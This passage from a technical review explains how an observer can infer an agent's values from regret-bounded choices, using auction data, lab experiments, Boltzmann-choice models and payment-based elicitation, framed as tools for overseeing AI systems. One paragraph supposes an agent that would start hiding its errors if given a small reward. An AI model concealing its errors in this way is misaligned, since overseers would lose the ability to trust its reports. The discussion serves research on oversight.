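On a graph with $v$ on the horizontal axis and $r$ on the vertical axis, each inequality allows the points on or above a straight line. The rationalizable set is the region on or above all of these lines. It is convex because any weighted average of two points that satisfy a linear inequality also satisfies it. For any budget, the values that fit therefore form a single interval, and the observer only has to find its ends. The lower edge of the region is the regret curve, which shows how much regret the buyer would have had at each possible value. All this depends on the payoff being linear in the unknown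 value. Nekipelov and colleagues warn that in other games the set can have any shape.

### A worked example

A seller posts a price of 0.3 in 50 rounds and 0.7 in another 50. The buyer's bid is the highest price it will accept, and when it buys, it pays the posted price. It buys 45 times at 0.3 and 5 times at 0.7, so it gets the item in half of the rounds and pays 17 in total, or an average of 0.17 per round. Bidding the same amount in every round could lead to only three different results.

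| Fixed alternative | Allocation | Payment | $\Delta x$ | $\Delta p$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.17 | $v \ge 0.34 - 2r$ |
| Buy only at 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.02 | $r \ge 0.02$ |
| Always buy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.33 | $v \le 0.66 + 2r$ |

The middle condition doesn't involve $v$. The buyer missed five chances to buy at 0.3 and bought five times at 0.7 instead, which cost it an extra 0.4 each time regardless of $v$, so its regret is at least 2 in total, or 0.02 per round. If the regret budget is 0.02 per round, $v$ lies between 0.30 and 0.70. If the budget is 0.05, $v$ lies between 0.24 and 0.76. No value of $v$ fits a budget below 0.02, so an observer who assumed 0.01 would discover that the assumption was false.

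A budget can also be too large to be useful. The standard guarantee for exponential weights, with two options and 100 rounds, is about 0.17 per round. A budget that large would allow every value from 0 to 1 here. To narrow that range, an observer needs either a much longer record or some reason to think the buyer did better than its worst-case guarantee.

More varied prices narrow the interval. Suppose the seller posts 0.3, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.7 in 25 rounds each, and the buyer buys 25 times at 0.3, 20 times at 0.45, 5 times at 0.55 and never at 0.7. It again buys 50 times, missing five bargains and buying five times at a higher price, but each purchase at 0.55 instead of 0.45 costs only 0.1 more.

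| Budget per round | Values that fit, two prices | Values that fit, four prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | None | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.285 to 0.715 |

The extra prices help a lot when the budget is small and much less when it is large. More rounds at the same two prices would help only up to a point, because even a buyer that never made a mistake could have any value between 0.30 and 0.70. Later sections consider prices that never change and prices the overseer picks in order to learn.

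### What the observer has to know

To calculate $\Delta x$ and $\Delta p$, the observer must know what every alternative bid would have won and cost. An overseer who posts the prices already knows this. Hartline points out that the rationalizable set then follows exactly from the recorded rounds and is not a statistical estimate. An observer with only partial information can still estimate $\Delta x$ and $\Delta p$ if the learner tries each option often enough and with probabilities the observer knows. Hartline also notes that assuming low swap regret gives a smaller rationalizable set, because low swap regret implies low ordinary regret.

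In a large market, the observer may have only a sample of auctions. Nekipelov and colleagues show that, under mild smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated set shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about eight times as many auctions. An earlier method that assumed equilibrium, where each bidder's bid is the best response to the others, had almost the same rate. The weaker assumption of small regret therefore adds little sampling error, but a larger sample doesn't shrink the true set, which may be wide. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to two-player games in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, finding the best possible rates for estimating all the payoffs that fit equilibrium or near-equilibrium play.

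The observer also needs the right payoff formula. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) proves that knowing how a player ranks the outcomes isn't enough to determine its regret. Changing the payoff numbers while preserving the ranking can turn a no-regret record into one with regret. In the auction model, money provides the scale for the payoffs. If the buyer cares about anything besides the item and the money, the interval may not contain the buyer's true value.

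### Tests on real advertisers

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertising accounts on Bing over one week. All nine were in the same industry and changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that software placed the bids. Each account had many listings, each pairing an ad with a search keyword. For every listing, the researchers looked for the value per click that minimized regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

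For about 30% of the listings in an account, some value gave almost zero or negative regret. For the other 70%, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many listings were still in a learning phase. For example, the bid on one listing with a high minimum regret was rising during the week. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of their inferred value, and this share tended to be slightly smaller for listings with higher regret.

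Bing didn't know what a click was worth to its advertisers, so this test shows whether the records are consistent with small regret, not whether the inferred values are right. The consistency result is mixed. An overseer who assumed a near-zero regret budget for every listing would have been wrong about most of them, even though these were frequent bidders, whom the theory should suit best.

The follow-up, *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos, 2017), studied estate agents who bid for advertising space on the property site Zillow. Zillow recommended a bid to each agent, but the agents set their own. In the six most active markets, the researchers inferred each agent's value from its bids and compared its regret with the regret it would have had by always following the recommendation. About 21% of agents did worse than the recommendation, 29% did better and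 half did equally well, including those who followed it.

The method had a limitation in the Zillow data. Most agents had small budgets and spent them in full, so a range of bids would have cost them the same amount. Once an agent is getting as much advertising as its budget allows, its bids are consistent with any higher value, and the rationalizable set has no upper limit. A system that has used up its compute allowance could pose the same problem for an overseer. Jalaly and colleagues also stress that the regret they infer is a lower bound, because they choose the value that minimizes it, so an agent with a different true value did worse than its inferred regret suggests.

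### A test with known values

To check the accuracy of inferred values, researchers need to know the true ones. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) used an experiment in which 120 people played advertisers in groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second, for five ad positions. The experimenters randomly assigned each player a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Half of the groups used a format called VCG, in which bidding one's true value is always best. The others used the generalised second-price format common in search advertising, in which bidding less is often better.

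The players never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often over time. Nisan and Noti discarded the first half of each session as a learning period and estimated each player's value from the remaining 750 auctions.

| Format | Method | Typical error, as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Least regret | 23.37% |
| VCG | Average bid (equilibrium-based) | 23.38% |
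| Second-price | Least regret | 25.51% |
| Second-price | Best response to the others' bids | 28.94% |
| Second-price | Equilibrium with VCG-like prices | 30.60% |

The least-regret method was thus about as accurate as methods that make stronger assumptions. In the second-price format, its advantage was statistically significant only over the last method in the table. An error of about a quarter is still large when the highest possible value is only about twice the lowest.

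The errors were also larger for players with low values. In the second half, players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what their best fixed bid would have earned, while players with the lowest value lost more than 50%. In the VCG format, the typical estimation error was about 13% for the highest value and around 40% for the lowest. The method tended to overestimate low values, and in the second-price format its estimate of the lowest value averaged 137% of the true value.

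Nisan and Noti suggest that the low-value players were frustrated because playing well meant accepting the worst ad positions, so they kept trying to win better ones. Values were assigned at random, so the bad bidding wasn't simply due to lower ability. A learning algorithm may not have this weakness, but the result shows that an agent's regret can depend on the value the observer is trying to infer. A single regret budget for all agents would then be too generous for some and too strict for others.

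Jalaly and colleagues blamed the failure on relative regret, which favours high values because it divides by a larger payoff. However, the procedure in the 2018 paper minimises absolute regret and still overestimates the low values.

### Choosing the value with the least regret

A rationalizable set is hard to summarise for thousands of listings, so researchers usually report the value with the least regret, which is the value at which the buyer looks most competent. Hartline calls this a reasonable way to pick one point from the set. Nisan and Noti (2017) justify the choice statistically in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*. If records become exponentially less likely as their regret rises, the least-regret value is the most likely one. This is a good reason to use it for an agent that rarely makes mistakes, but small average regret doesn't guarantee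 that the estimate is close to the true value.

In the example with two prices, the rule doesn't pick a single value, because every value from 0.30 to 0.70 gives a regret of 0.02. The buyer's mistakes in that example were balanced between buying too little and buying too much. One-sided mistakes are more misleading. Suppose a buyer with a value of 0.5 buys all 50 times at 0.3 and 20 times at 0.7. Its regret is 20 × 0.2 = 4, or 0.04 per round. But a buyer with a value of 0.7 would be indifferent to buying at 0.7, so the same record would give it zero regret. The least-regret estimate is therefore 0.7, and the rule counts all the mistakes as evidence of preference. The full set is less misleading, since with a budget of 0.04 it contains every value from 0.50 to about 0.83.

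The rule can also fail when the true regret is zero. The buyer in the previous section had a value of 1/4 and stopped buying at round 800, with zero regret. For a buyer with a value of 1/2, the same record would have earned 200 more than either always buying or never buying, so its regret would be −200. This is the lowest regret at any value, so the estimate is 1/2, twice the true value. A seller that varies its prices to exploit the buyer can also mislead an observer who uses this rule.

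Nisan and Noti focus on regret curves that are much steeper on one side than the other. In one example, a player repeatedly chooses between Up and Down while an opponent chooses Left or Right. Up pays an unknown amount $x$ against Left and nothing against Right, while Down pays 9 against Left and 10 against Right. The player chose Up only 11% of the time, and the whole-number value of $x$ that gives the least regret is 13. Above about 13.7, each extra unit of $x$ adds 0.61 to regret, because the player would have missed that unit in the 61% of rounds where it chose Down against Left. Below that point, each unit less adds only 0.07. The player's regret would therefore be large if the true value were well above 13 but small if it were well below, and the true value was in fact 10.

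Their alternative averages all the possible values and gives less weight to those with higher regret:

$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_v v\,e^{-\lambda r(v)}}{\sum_v e^{-\lambda r(v)}},$$

where $r(v)$ is the regret per round that the agent would have had with value $v$. A large $\lambda$ brings the estimate close to the least-regret value, and a $\lambda$ near zero brings it to the middle of whatever range the analyst considers. With $\lambda = 3$, the estimate in the example is 10.2.

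Nisan and Noti tested this method on the auction experiment and on 108 sessions of simple two-player games that other researchers had run. The table gives root-mean-square errors, in coins for the auctions and in payoff units for the games. For the games, they searched for payoffs between 0 and 22.

| Data | Equilibrium-based | Least regret | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
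| VCG auctions | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Second-price auctions | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

The improvement is large and holds for a wide range of $\lambda$. But in games where the two players' payoffs always added up to the same amount, the least-regret estimate was more accurate when Nisan and Noti used this fact to combine the evidence from both players. Averaging also can't correct mistakes that consistently go one way. For the buyer with a value of 0.5 that bought too often at 0.7, the weighted average is about 0.68 if $\lambda$ follows their rule of thumb. An overseer who doesn't know what kind of mistakes a system makes should therefore rely on the interval and treat either estimate as a guess.

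### Predicting the next choice

An observer may care more about predicting what the agent will do when the terms change than about the value itself. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) tested such predictions on two weeks of Bing auction data from several thousand bidders. They estimated each bidder's value with the weighted average, which was more stable than the least-regret value. They then assumed that bidders gradually adjust their bids in the direction that would have raised their last payoff, and fitted the size of the adjustments to past bids.

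When conditions stayed similar, the learning model's forecasts were off by 12.0% on average, compared with 10.4% for the best statistical forecast based on past bids alone. The researchers also picked days on which daytime bids were much higher than the night-time bids the models had learned from. On those days the learning model did better, with an error of 16.5% against 19.1%. A neural network that also received the price and click data came close to the learning model, so much of the advantage seems to come from that information. A model in which bidders immediately made the best response to the latest conditions had larger errors than the learning model in both tests, 27.4% in the first and 19.7% in the second.

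The forecasts improved further when Noti and Syrgkanis assumed that bidders also aim for a certain level of visibility. The median error in similar conditions fell from 9.3% to 7.8%, and forecasts improved for 68% of bidders. This suggests that a value per click captures only part of what these advertisers want, and that a model can predict choices fairly well while misdescribing the preference behind them.

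In theory, a predictor can forecast an agent's choices without settling on one set of values. In *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that repeatedly picks one of $k$ options. Each option has a fixed average value, which the predictor doesn't know, and a cost that changes from round to round. The agent and the predictor can both see the costs in advance. The agent's regret is at most $f(T)$, measured against the best option in each round, which is a stricter benchmark than the best fixed option.

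The predictor keeps a list of all the combinations of values that fit the agent's choices so far. In each round, it picks the option that is best for the largest share of these combinations. If the agent never makes a mistake, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining combinations, because the agent's actual choice was best for no more than half of them. When the agent does make mistakes, the elimination is slower. Alaei and colleagues prove that if the agent itself had made the predictor's picks, its total regret would have been at most

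$$O\big(k^4\,(f(T)+1)\log T\big).$$

The guarantee is weak when there are many options, since $k^4$ is 10,000 for ten options. Some loss is unavoidable, because the predictor can only guess if just two options are affordable in each round and the agent has never faced either before. Alaei and colleagues use this case to show that no method can guarantee a regret below $k/4$, even for a perfect agent.

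They judge predictions by regret because an agent's exact choice is sometimes unpredictable, as when two options are equally good. If the best option always beats the others by some fixed margin, their bound also limits the number of wrong predictions. The problem is hard because the costs change. If the costs were fixed, the predictor could just name the option the agent had picked most often.

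## Fixed options reveal the favourite but not the strength of preference

For options that never change, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove how well an observer who assumes only a regret budget can guess a system's favourite. They also show that most of the system's other preferences stay hidden. Their simplest setting has no payments, and each of the k options has a fixed utility between 0 and 1.

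Their observer is an AI system watching a person. Reversing the roles doesn't affect the results about regret, because the proofs use only the list of picks and the budget. The reversal matters more for the model of noisy choice discussed below, which researchers developed to describe people and which, unlike a regret budget, doesn't allow for deliberate mistakes.

With fixed utilities, the same option is best in every round, so regret is a sum of losses that are never negative. If the system picks option $a$ a total of $N_a$ times, and $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the favourite's utility and that of $a$, then

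$$R(T) = \sum_a N_a\,\Delta_a.$$

A system therefore can't build up negative regret and spend it later, as the buyer did in the selling examples.

### Predicting the favourite

Suppose the overseer guesses the system's favourite option in each round. The loss from a wrong guess is the true favourite's utility minus the guessed option's utility. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the total loss the best-response distance, and show that the overseer can keep it small by always guessing the system's previous pick.

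The proof takes a few lines. In round 1 there is no previous pick, so the overseer names any option, which costs at most 1. In every later round, the overseer names $a_{t-1}$ and loses exactly what the system lost one round earlier. If $a^*$ is the favourite and $b$ the first guess, the total is

$$\big[u(a^*)-u(b)\big] + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\big[u(a^*)-u(a_{t-1})\big] \;\le\; 1 + f(T).$$

The overseer repeats the system's mistakes one round later, so its total error is at most the system's regret budget plus 1. With three options and 10,000 rounds, the standard guarantee for exponential weights limits regret to about 210. An overseer who assumes this budget loses at most about 0.021 per round on average, even without knowing the system's learning rule.

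This limits the total loss from the guesses but not the loss from any particular guess. An overseer who wants a single answer at the end can instead name the option the system chose most often. The system chose that option at least $T/k$ times, so its gap is at most $k f(T)/T$, or 0.063 in the example.

More generally, an option that the system picked $N$ times can be at most $f(T)/N$ worse than the favourite. If the system picked three options 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 times, their gaps are at most 0.035, 0.07 and 0.21. Under a tight budget, varied picks are therefore evidence that the system is nearly indifferent between the options it picked. But no record of choices can put a lower limit on a gap, because a system that values every option equally has zero regret whatever it picks. The overseer can conclude only that the system likes the "favourite" at least about as much as any other option.

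Abdel Sadek and colleagues also state a version for systems whose actions change their situation. The overseer remembers the system's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus $f(T)$. They say in one sentence that the same proof works, but this step needs more care because copying an old action could lead to states the system didn't visit.

### Why the strength stays hidden

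Suppose the system picks option 1 in every round. Its regret is zero whether its utilities are (1, 0, 0), so that it cares only about option 1, or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so that it is indifferent. The overseer sees the same record in both cases, so it has to give the same estimate. The best compromise is the midpoint, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which is wrong about option 1 by 1/3 in either case. Over 10,000 rounds, the sum of each round's largest error is at least 3,333 in one of the two cases.

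Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can guarantee that its total error in estimating the full utilities grows more slowly than $T$. The two sets of utilities are a fixed distance apart, so in every round any estimate is at least half that distance from one of them. The utilities in each set sum to 1, so the sets don't differ by a constant added to every option. A smaller regret budget doesn't help, because the regret is already zero.

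The example meets the paper's definition of learning, which concerns regret under the system's actual utilities. The usual definition requires a rule to do well whatever the payoffs, and this system doesn't meet it. If option 2 had been the best, the system would never have found out, and its regret would have grown forever.

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that meets the stricter definition and still hides the strength of preference. Under this rule, called explore-then-commit, the system chooses at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then stays with whichever option has given the best rewards. An observer learns nothing about utility from the random choices, and learns only which option won from the later ones. If rewards are free of noise, the system can try each option once and then commit. With three options, its regret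 is then at most 2 for any utilities, and it chooses 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1 and so on, whether the utilities are (1, 0.99, 0.98) or (1, 0, 0).

Guo and colleagues prove that, when payoffs are noisy, an observer can't generally estimate an option's average payoff with an error much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the expected number of times the learner tries it. This is true even if the observer knows the learning rule. Halving the unavoidable error takes four times as many trials, and each trial of an inferior option adds to the learner's regret. With a tighter budget, the overseer therefore learns more about the favourite but has less evidence about how bad the other options are.

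Mistakes can be informative if the observer understands how the learner makes them. The 2019 paper *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* analyses a robot that helps a person who is still learning what they like. The paper shows that some learning strategies work badly alone but reveal enough about the person's preferences for the robot to help effectively, so people who learn better alone don't always do better with the robot. *Accounting for Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences* reports small examples in which watching a learner leads to better inferences than watching someone whose behaviour is fixed. An overseer who knows only a regret budget can't count on this advantage.

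### When the options change

Knowing an agent's favourite option is enough to predict its choices while the options stay the same, but not always when they change. Suppose an operator knows only that an agent prefers job queue A to queues B and C. If A closes, the agent's next choice depends on how it ranks B and C. If the operator wants to move the agent to B while A is still open, the bonus required depends on how strongly the agent prefers A to B. If the agent can choose between B for certain and a gamble between A and C, its choice depends on how the gap between A and B compares with the gap between B and C.

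The same problem arises with safety. An agent that always reports its errors may be strongly averse to hiding them, or it may be almost indifferent and find reporting slightly easier. Its record is the same in both cases, but a small reward for hiding errors would change only the almost indifferent agent's behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the best action may not be very useful in practice, and that one may want inferred utilities that still lead to good behaviour in a new environment. In an example from *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two experts both behave almost optimally according to an inferred reward function, but a system that optimises that function in a new environment performs badly under the experts' true reward function.

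### Boltzmann choice

To recover the full utilities, the overseer needs a stronger assumption. The usual one is Boltzmann choice, under which the system picks option $a$ with probability

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(b)}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the system picks better options. At $\beta = 0$ it picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large it picks its favourite almost every time. Every option keeps some chance of being picked, and a smaller chance shows that the system dislikes the option more.

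Under this assumption, the overseer has strong evidence that the constant chooser is not indifferent, because an indifferent system with three options would pick option 1 ten times in a row with a probability of only 1 in 59,049. But if the assumption is wrong and the system repeats its first choice out of habit, the overseer will mistake the habit for a strong preference.

To allow for learning, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the system choose according to its current estimates of its utilities and assume that these estimates approach the truth. They require the largest error in each round's estimates, summed over all $T$ rounds, to stay below some $g(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$. This budget applies to estimation errors rather than regret.

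The overseer's method is to treat the share of past picks $\hat p(a)$ as if it were the Boltzmann probability and solve for the utilities. Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another gives

$$u(a)-u(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\hat p(a)}{\hat p(b)}.$$

The overseer can recover only the differences between utilities, so the overseer fixes their sum, here at zero. Suppose the system picks among three options with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

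| Option | Share of picks | Utility if β = 1 | Utility if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.96 | −0.48 |

The system picks option 1 twice as often as option 2, so the gap between them is $\ln 2/\beta$, which is 0.69 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.35 at $\beta = 2$.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the largest error of this averaging estimate in round $t$ is at most

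$$\frac{2}{\beta\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k(T-1)/\epsilon)}{t-1}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\cdot\frac{g(t-1)}{t-1}.$$

The square-root term comes from chance variation in the picks, and the other term from the system's mistaken estimates. $\kappa_t$ is the smallest share of picks for any option, either in the record so far or in the long run. If $\kappa_t$ stays well above zero and $g$ grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the total error grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

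The guarantee is loose. With frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $\beta = 1$ and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is about 1.06 after 10,000 rounds, more than the 0.69 gap between the top two options. After a million rounds it is about 0.12. If the picks are independent and their probabilities don't change, the typical error is much smaller, with a standard error for the gap of about 0.02 after 10,000 rounds.

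Rarely picked options are a more serious problem, because the bound grows as $\kappa_t$ shrinks. With the utilities from the $\beta = 1$ column and a true $\beta$ of 10, the system would pick option 3 about once in 60 million rounds. Until it does, the formula contains the logarithm of zero and gives no estimate, so the guarantee applies only once the system has picked every option.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, find the same obstacle for a broader family of learners that choose at random. They estimate gaps only in rounds where both the chosen option and the most-picked one have a substantial probability, because in other rounds a tiny error in the probability can produce a huge error in the gap. In their simulations with four options, the share of usable rounds fell towards zero as the learners settled on one option.

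Petriconi and colleagues also aim to recover only what the learner currently believes about its options, not the options' true values. The learner bases its next choice on these beliefs, which can be wrong. The averaging estimate reaches the true utilities only because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the system's beliefs reach them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an overseer can predict a Boltzmann learner's long-run choice probabilities with a total error of order $\beta\sqrt{kT}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are. They conjecture a similar bound for systems that move between states. They add that either result would limit the best-response distance to the same order, but their proof involves a square root and, as written, gives order $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. They also leave open whether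 their bounds are the best possible and whether the results extend to noisy payoffs.

### Boltzmann choice and the regret budget

A system with a fixed $\beta$ keeps picking inferior options even when it knows its utilities perfectly. With the frequencies above and $\beta = 1$, it loses an average of 0.39 per round, or about 3,870 over 10,000 rounds. Its regret grows in proportion to $T$, so it is not a no-regret system. The assumption of fixed-$\beta$ Boltzmann choice therefore has to replace the regret budget rather than supplement it.

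The two assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same record. A budget of 210 limits the gap between options 1 and 3 to 0.21, while Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$ puts it at 1.79. For both assumptions to hold over these 10,000 rounds, $\beta$ would have to be at least 18, which would make the gap less than 0.1.

A Boltzmann learner can become no-regret only if its $\beta$ rises over time. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows that with two options whose average payoffs differ by $\Delta$, $\beta$ must rise at least as fast as $(\ln t)/\Delta$ to keep regret near the lowest achievable level. But if $\beta$ exceeds $2\ln t$ from the start, the learner may settle permanently on the worse option. An observer would then see a confident choice that didn't match the learner's interests.

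A rising $\beta$ also distorts the averaging estimate. Suppose the gaps from option 1 to options 2 and 3 are 0.69 and 1.79, and $\beta$ is 1 for half the rounds and 3 for the other half. An overseer who assumes the average value of 2 estimates gaps of 0.64 and 1.33. The estimate is nearly right for option 2 but much too small for option 3, because most picks of option 3 come from the noisier half, where $\beta$ is 1.

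### The effect of a wrong β

If $\beta$ is constant but the overseer has the wrong value, every inferred gap is wrong by the same factor. For example, if the overseer assumes $\beta = 2$ when it is actually 1, each inferred gap is half its true size. A true gap of 0.7 between options 1 and 2 would be inferred as 0.35. If the overseer then offered a bonus of 0.4 for option 2, expecting it to outweigh the gap, the system would still prefer option 1.

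The choice frequencies still determine the ranking of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities. With the frequencies above, a system that maximises expected utility would prefer a gamble between options 1 and 3 to a guaranteed option 2 if the chance of option 1 were above 61%, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports more generally that a wrong $\beta$ doesn't change how the inferred utilities rank entire plans of action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to cases where $\beta$ depends on the utilities.

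Other errors are more serious. If a system's actions affect its later options, the overseer also has to know how those effects work and how much the system discounts the future. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error in either can make the inferred utilities badly wrong. They also show that two systems can behave almost identically and still rank their plans very differently. For example, a system that is nearly indifferent between three options picks them almost equally often, so a slight change in the frequencies can reverse the inferred ranking.

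The inferred gaps also depend on the form of noise assumed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a variant in which people follow the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and otherwise choose uniformly at random. Applying this variant to the frequencies above with $\beta = 1$ raises the gap between options 1 and 2 from 0.69 to 0.75 and the gap between options 2 and 3 from 1.10 to 1.39. The relative sizes of the gaps change, so the gamble now needs a 65% chance of option 1. The random picks in Exp3 could cause this kind of error.

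Economists have a more general version of this objection. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences without some assumption about the noise. Suppose the utility of x minus that of y is +1 in 60% of choices and −2 in the other 40%. The chooser picks x more often, although y is better on average by 0.2. The paper shows that response times can often show which option is preferred on average, because people decide faster when the difference in utility is large. An overseer would need separate evidence that an AI system's computing time follows the same pattern.

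Even if the Boltzmann form is right, choices among fixed options can't reveal $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every utility gives the same probabilities, so more data doesn't help. Researchers often set $\beta$ to 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it from case to case, with lower values where biases are likely to distort judgment, but this still requires outside information about reliability.

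Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found in simulations that setting $\beta$ too high did more harm than setting it too low (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022). Their robot had to infer a reward function from only five pieces of feedback, and a high $\beta$ made it treat each mistake as a deliberate choice. They therefore recommend erring on the low side. That advice suits an observer with little data, but an overseer who converts long-run choice frequencies into utilities will exaggerate every utility gap between options if $\beta$ is set too low.

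Ghosal and colleagues first estimate $\beta$, rather than guess it, from choices made under reward functions they already know. With twenty such pieces of feedback, their robot did about as well as if it had known the true value. Assigning a task with a known reward may not work as well for an AI system, because the system could pursue an assigned goal more or less consistently than it follows its own preferences. The overseer could instead attach a payment of known worth to one of the options it is asking about, which would set the scale within the same choice.

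## Learning preferences by varying the payments

The obvious way to use a payment of known worth is to attach it to the option the system likes less and raise it until the system switches. Suppose a system gets a utility of 0.7 from queue A and 0.3 from queue B, and values one unit of payment at one unit of utility. If it always chooses the option with the higher total of utility and payment in the current round, it stays in A until the payment on B exceeds 0.4, so the payment at which it switches reveals the difference in utility between the queues.

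Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that this works well for such an agent. A binary search halves the range of possible gaps in every round, so it finds each option's gap to within a thousandth in about ten rounds. Raising the bonus in small steps takes longer, but the operator pays nothing until the agent switches, so the whole search costs only one bonus of just over 0.4.

### Why a learner switches late

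Neither method is reliable if the agent learns from experience. A mean-based agent, for example, picks the queue with the higher past total. Suppose A is worth 0.4 more per round than B without a bonus, and the operator raises the bonus on B by 0.01 per round, starting from zero. B's total falls behind A's by 0.4 in the first round, by another 0.39 in the second, and so on, until it is about 8 behind when the bonus reaches 0.4. After that, B is worth more per round than A, but its total needs another 40 rounds to catch up. The agent therefore switches when the bonus is just over 0.8, and the operator infers a gap twice the true size.

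Raising the bonus more slowly doesn't help. At 0.001 per round, B falls behind by about 80 instead of 8, and the agent again switches at a bonus of about 0.8. If the bonus rises at the original rate but the agent has already worked for 100 rounds without one, B starts 40 behind and the agent switches at about 1.38.

An operator who knew the learning rule could correct for this, but a regret budget alone doesn't determine how late the switch will be. An agent with stored negative regret can delay even longer. If it has earned 50 units more than either queue alone would have, and the bonus on B is 0.5, each further round in A adds 0.1 to its regret. It could stay in A for 500 rounds before its regret rose above zero.

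Some related work avoids the problem by assuming more about the system. In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024), the basic agent picks the option with the highest sum of average past reward and current payment, and the principal knows this. The averages exclude past payments, so the agent responds to a new payment at once. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) allows the paid player to run any no-regret rule that meets a mild condition, even while it is still learning its own preferences. But it measures the player's regret against the best option given each round's offer, so a player that reacted to old offers would break the assumption. The principal in *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) estimates the smallest payment that would make the agent pick a given option, then adds a buffer, partly because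 it doesn't know how the agent behaves while learning.

### Lowering the payment on whatever the system picks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a method that needs only the regret budget. Instead of waiting for a switch, the overseer keeps adjusting the payments to make the system's current pick less attractive. With k options and T rounds, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a payment of 1 on every option, so that the payments add up to k.
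2. Let the system pick, pay it the amount on the option it picked, and record the pick.
3. Lower the payment on that option by a small step $\eta = \sqrt{k/T}$, then raise all k payments by $\eta/k$ to restore the total.
4. If a payment would leave the range from 0 to 2, use the closest set of payments that stays in the range and has the right total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until round T, then average the payments on each option over all rounds. The estimated utility of an option is minus its average payment.

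With two queues, each pick lowers the payment on the chosen queue by $\eta/2$ and raises the payment on the other by the same amount. The table shows this for an agent that sees the payments and always takes the better deal. The step of 0.16 is the right size for 78 rounds.

| Round | Payment on A | Payment on B | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.30 | A |
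| 2 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.62 | 1.38 | A |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.46 | A |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.46 | 1.54 | B |
| 5 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.46 | A |
| 6 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.46 | 1.54 | B |

From round 3 on, the payments alternate above and below 0.80 and 1.20, the values at which the two queues are equally attractive. After 78 rounds the averages are 0.804 and 1.196, so the estimated gap is 0.392.

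An agent with a longer memory makes the payments overshoot. If it compared past totals, it would keep picking A through round 6, when the payment on A would be down to 0.60. The payment would later have to rise again, and it might keep swinging around 0.80 for the whole run. The algorithm therefore reports the average payment rather than the last one.

An analyst can learn the agent's preferences from the payments needed to balance its picks, but almost nothing about them from the picks alone. Unless the payments hit the limits of 0 or 2, the agent picks each queue 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds, give or take about 71, because any larger imbalance would have pushed a payment out of range. An analyst who saw only the picks would conclude that the agent was indifferent.

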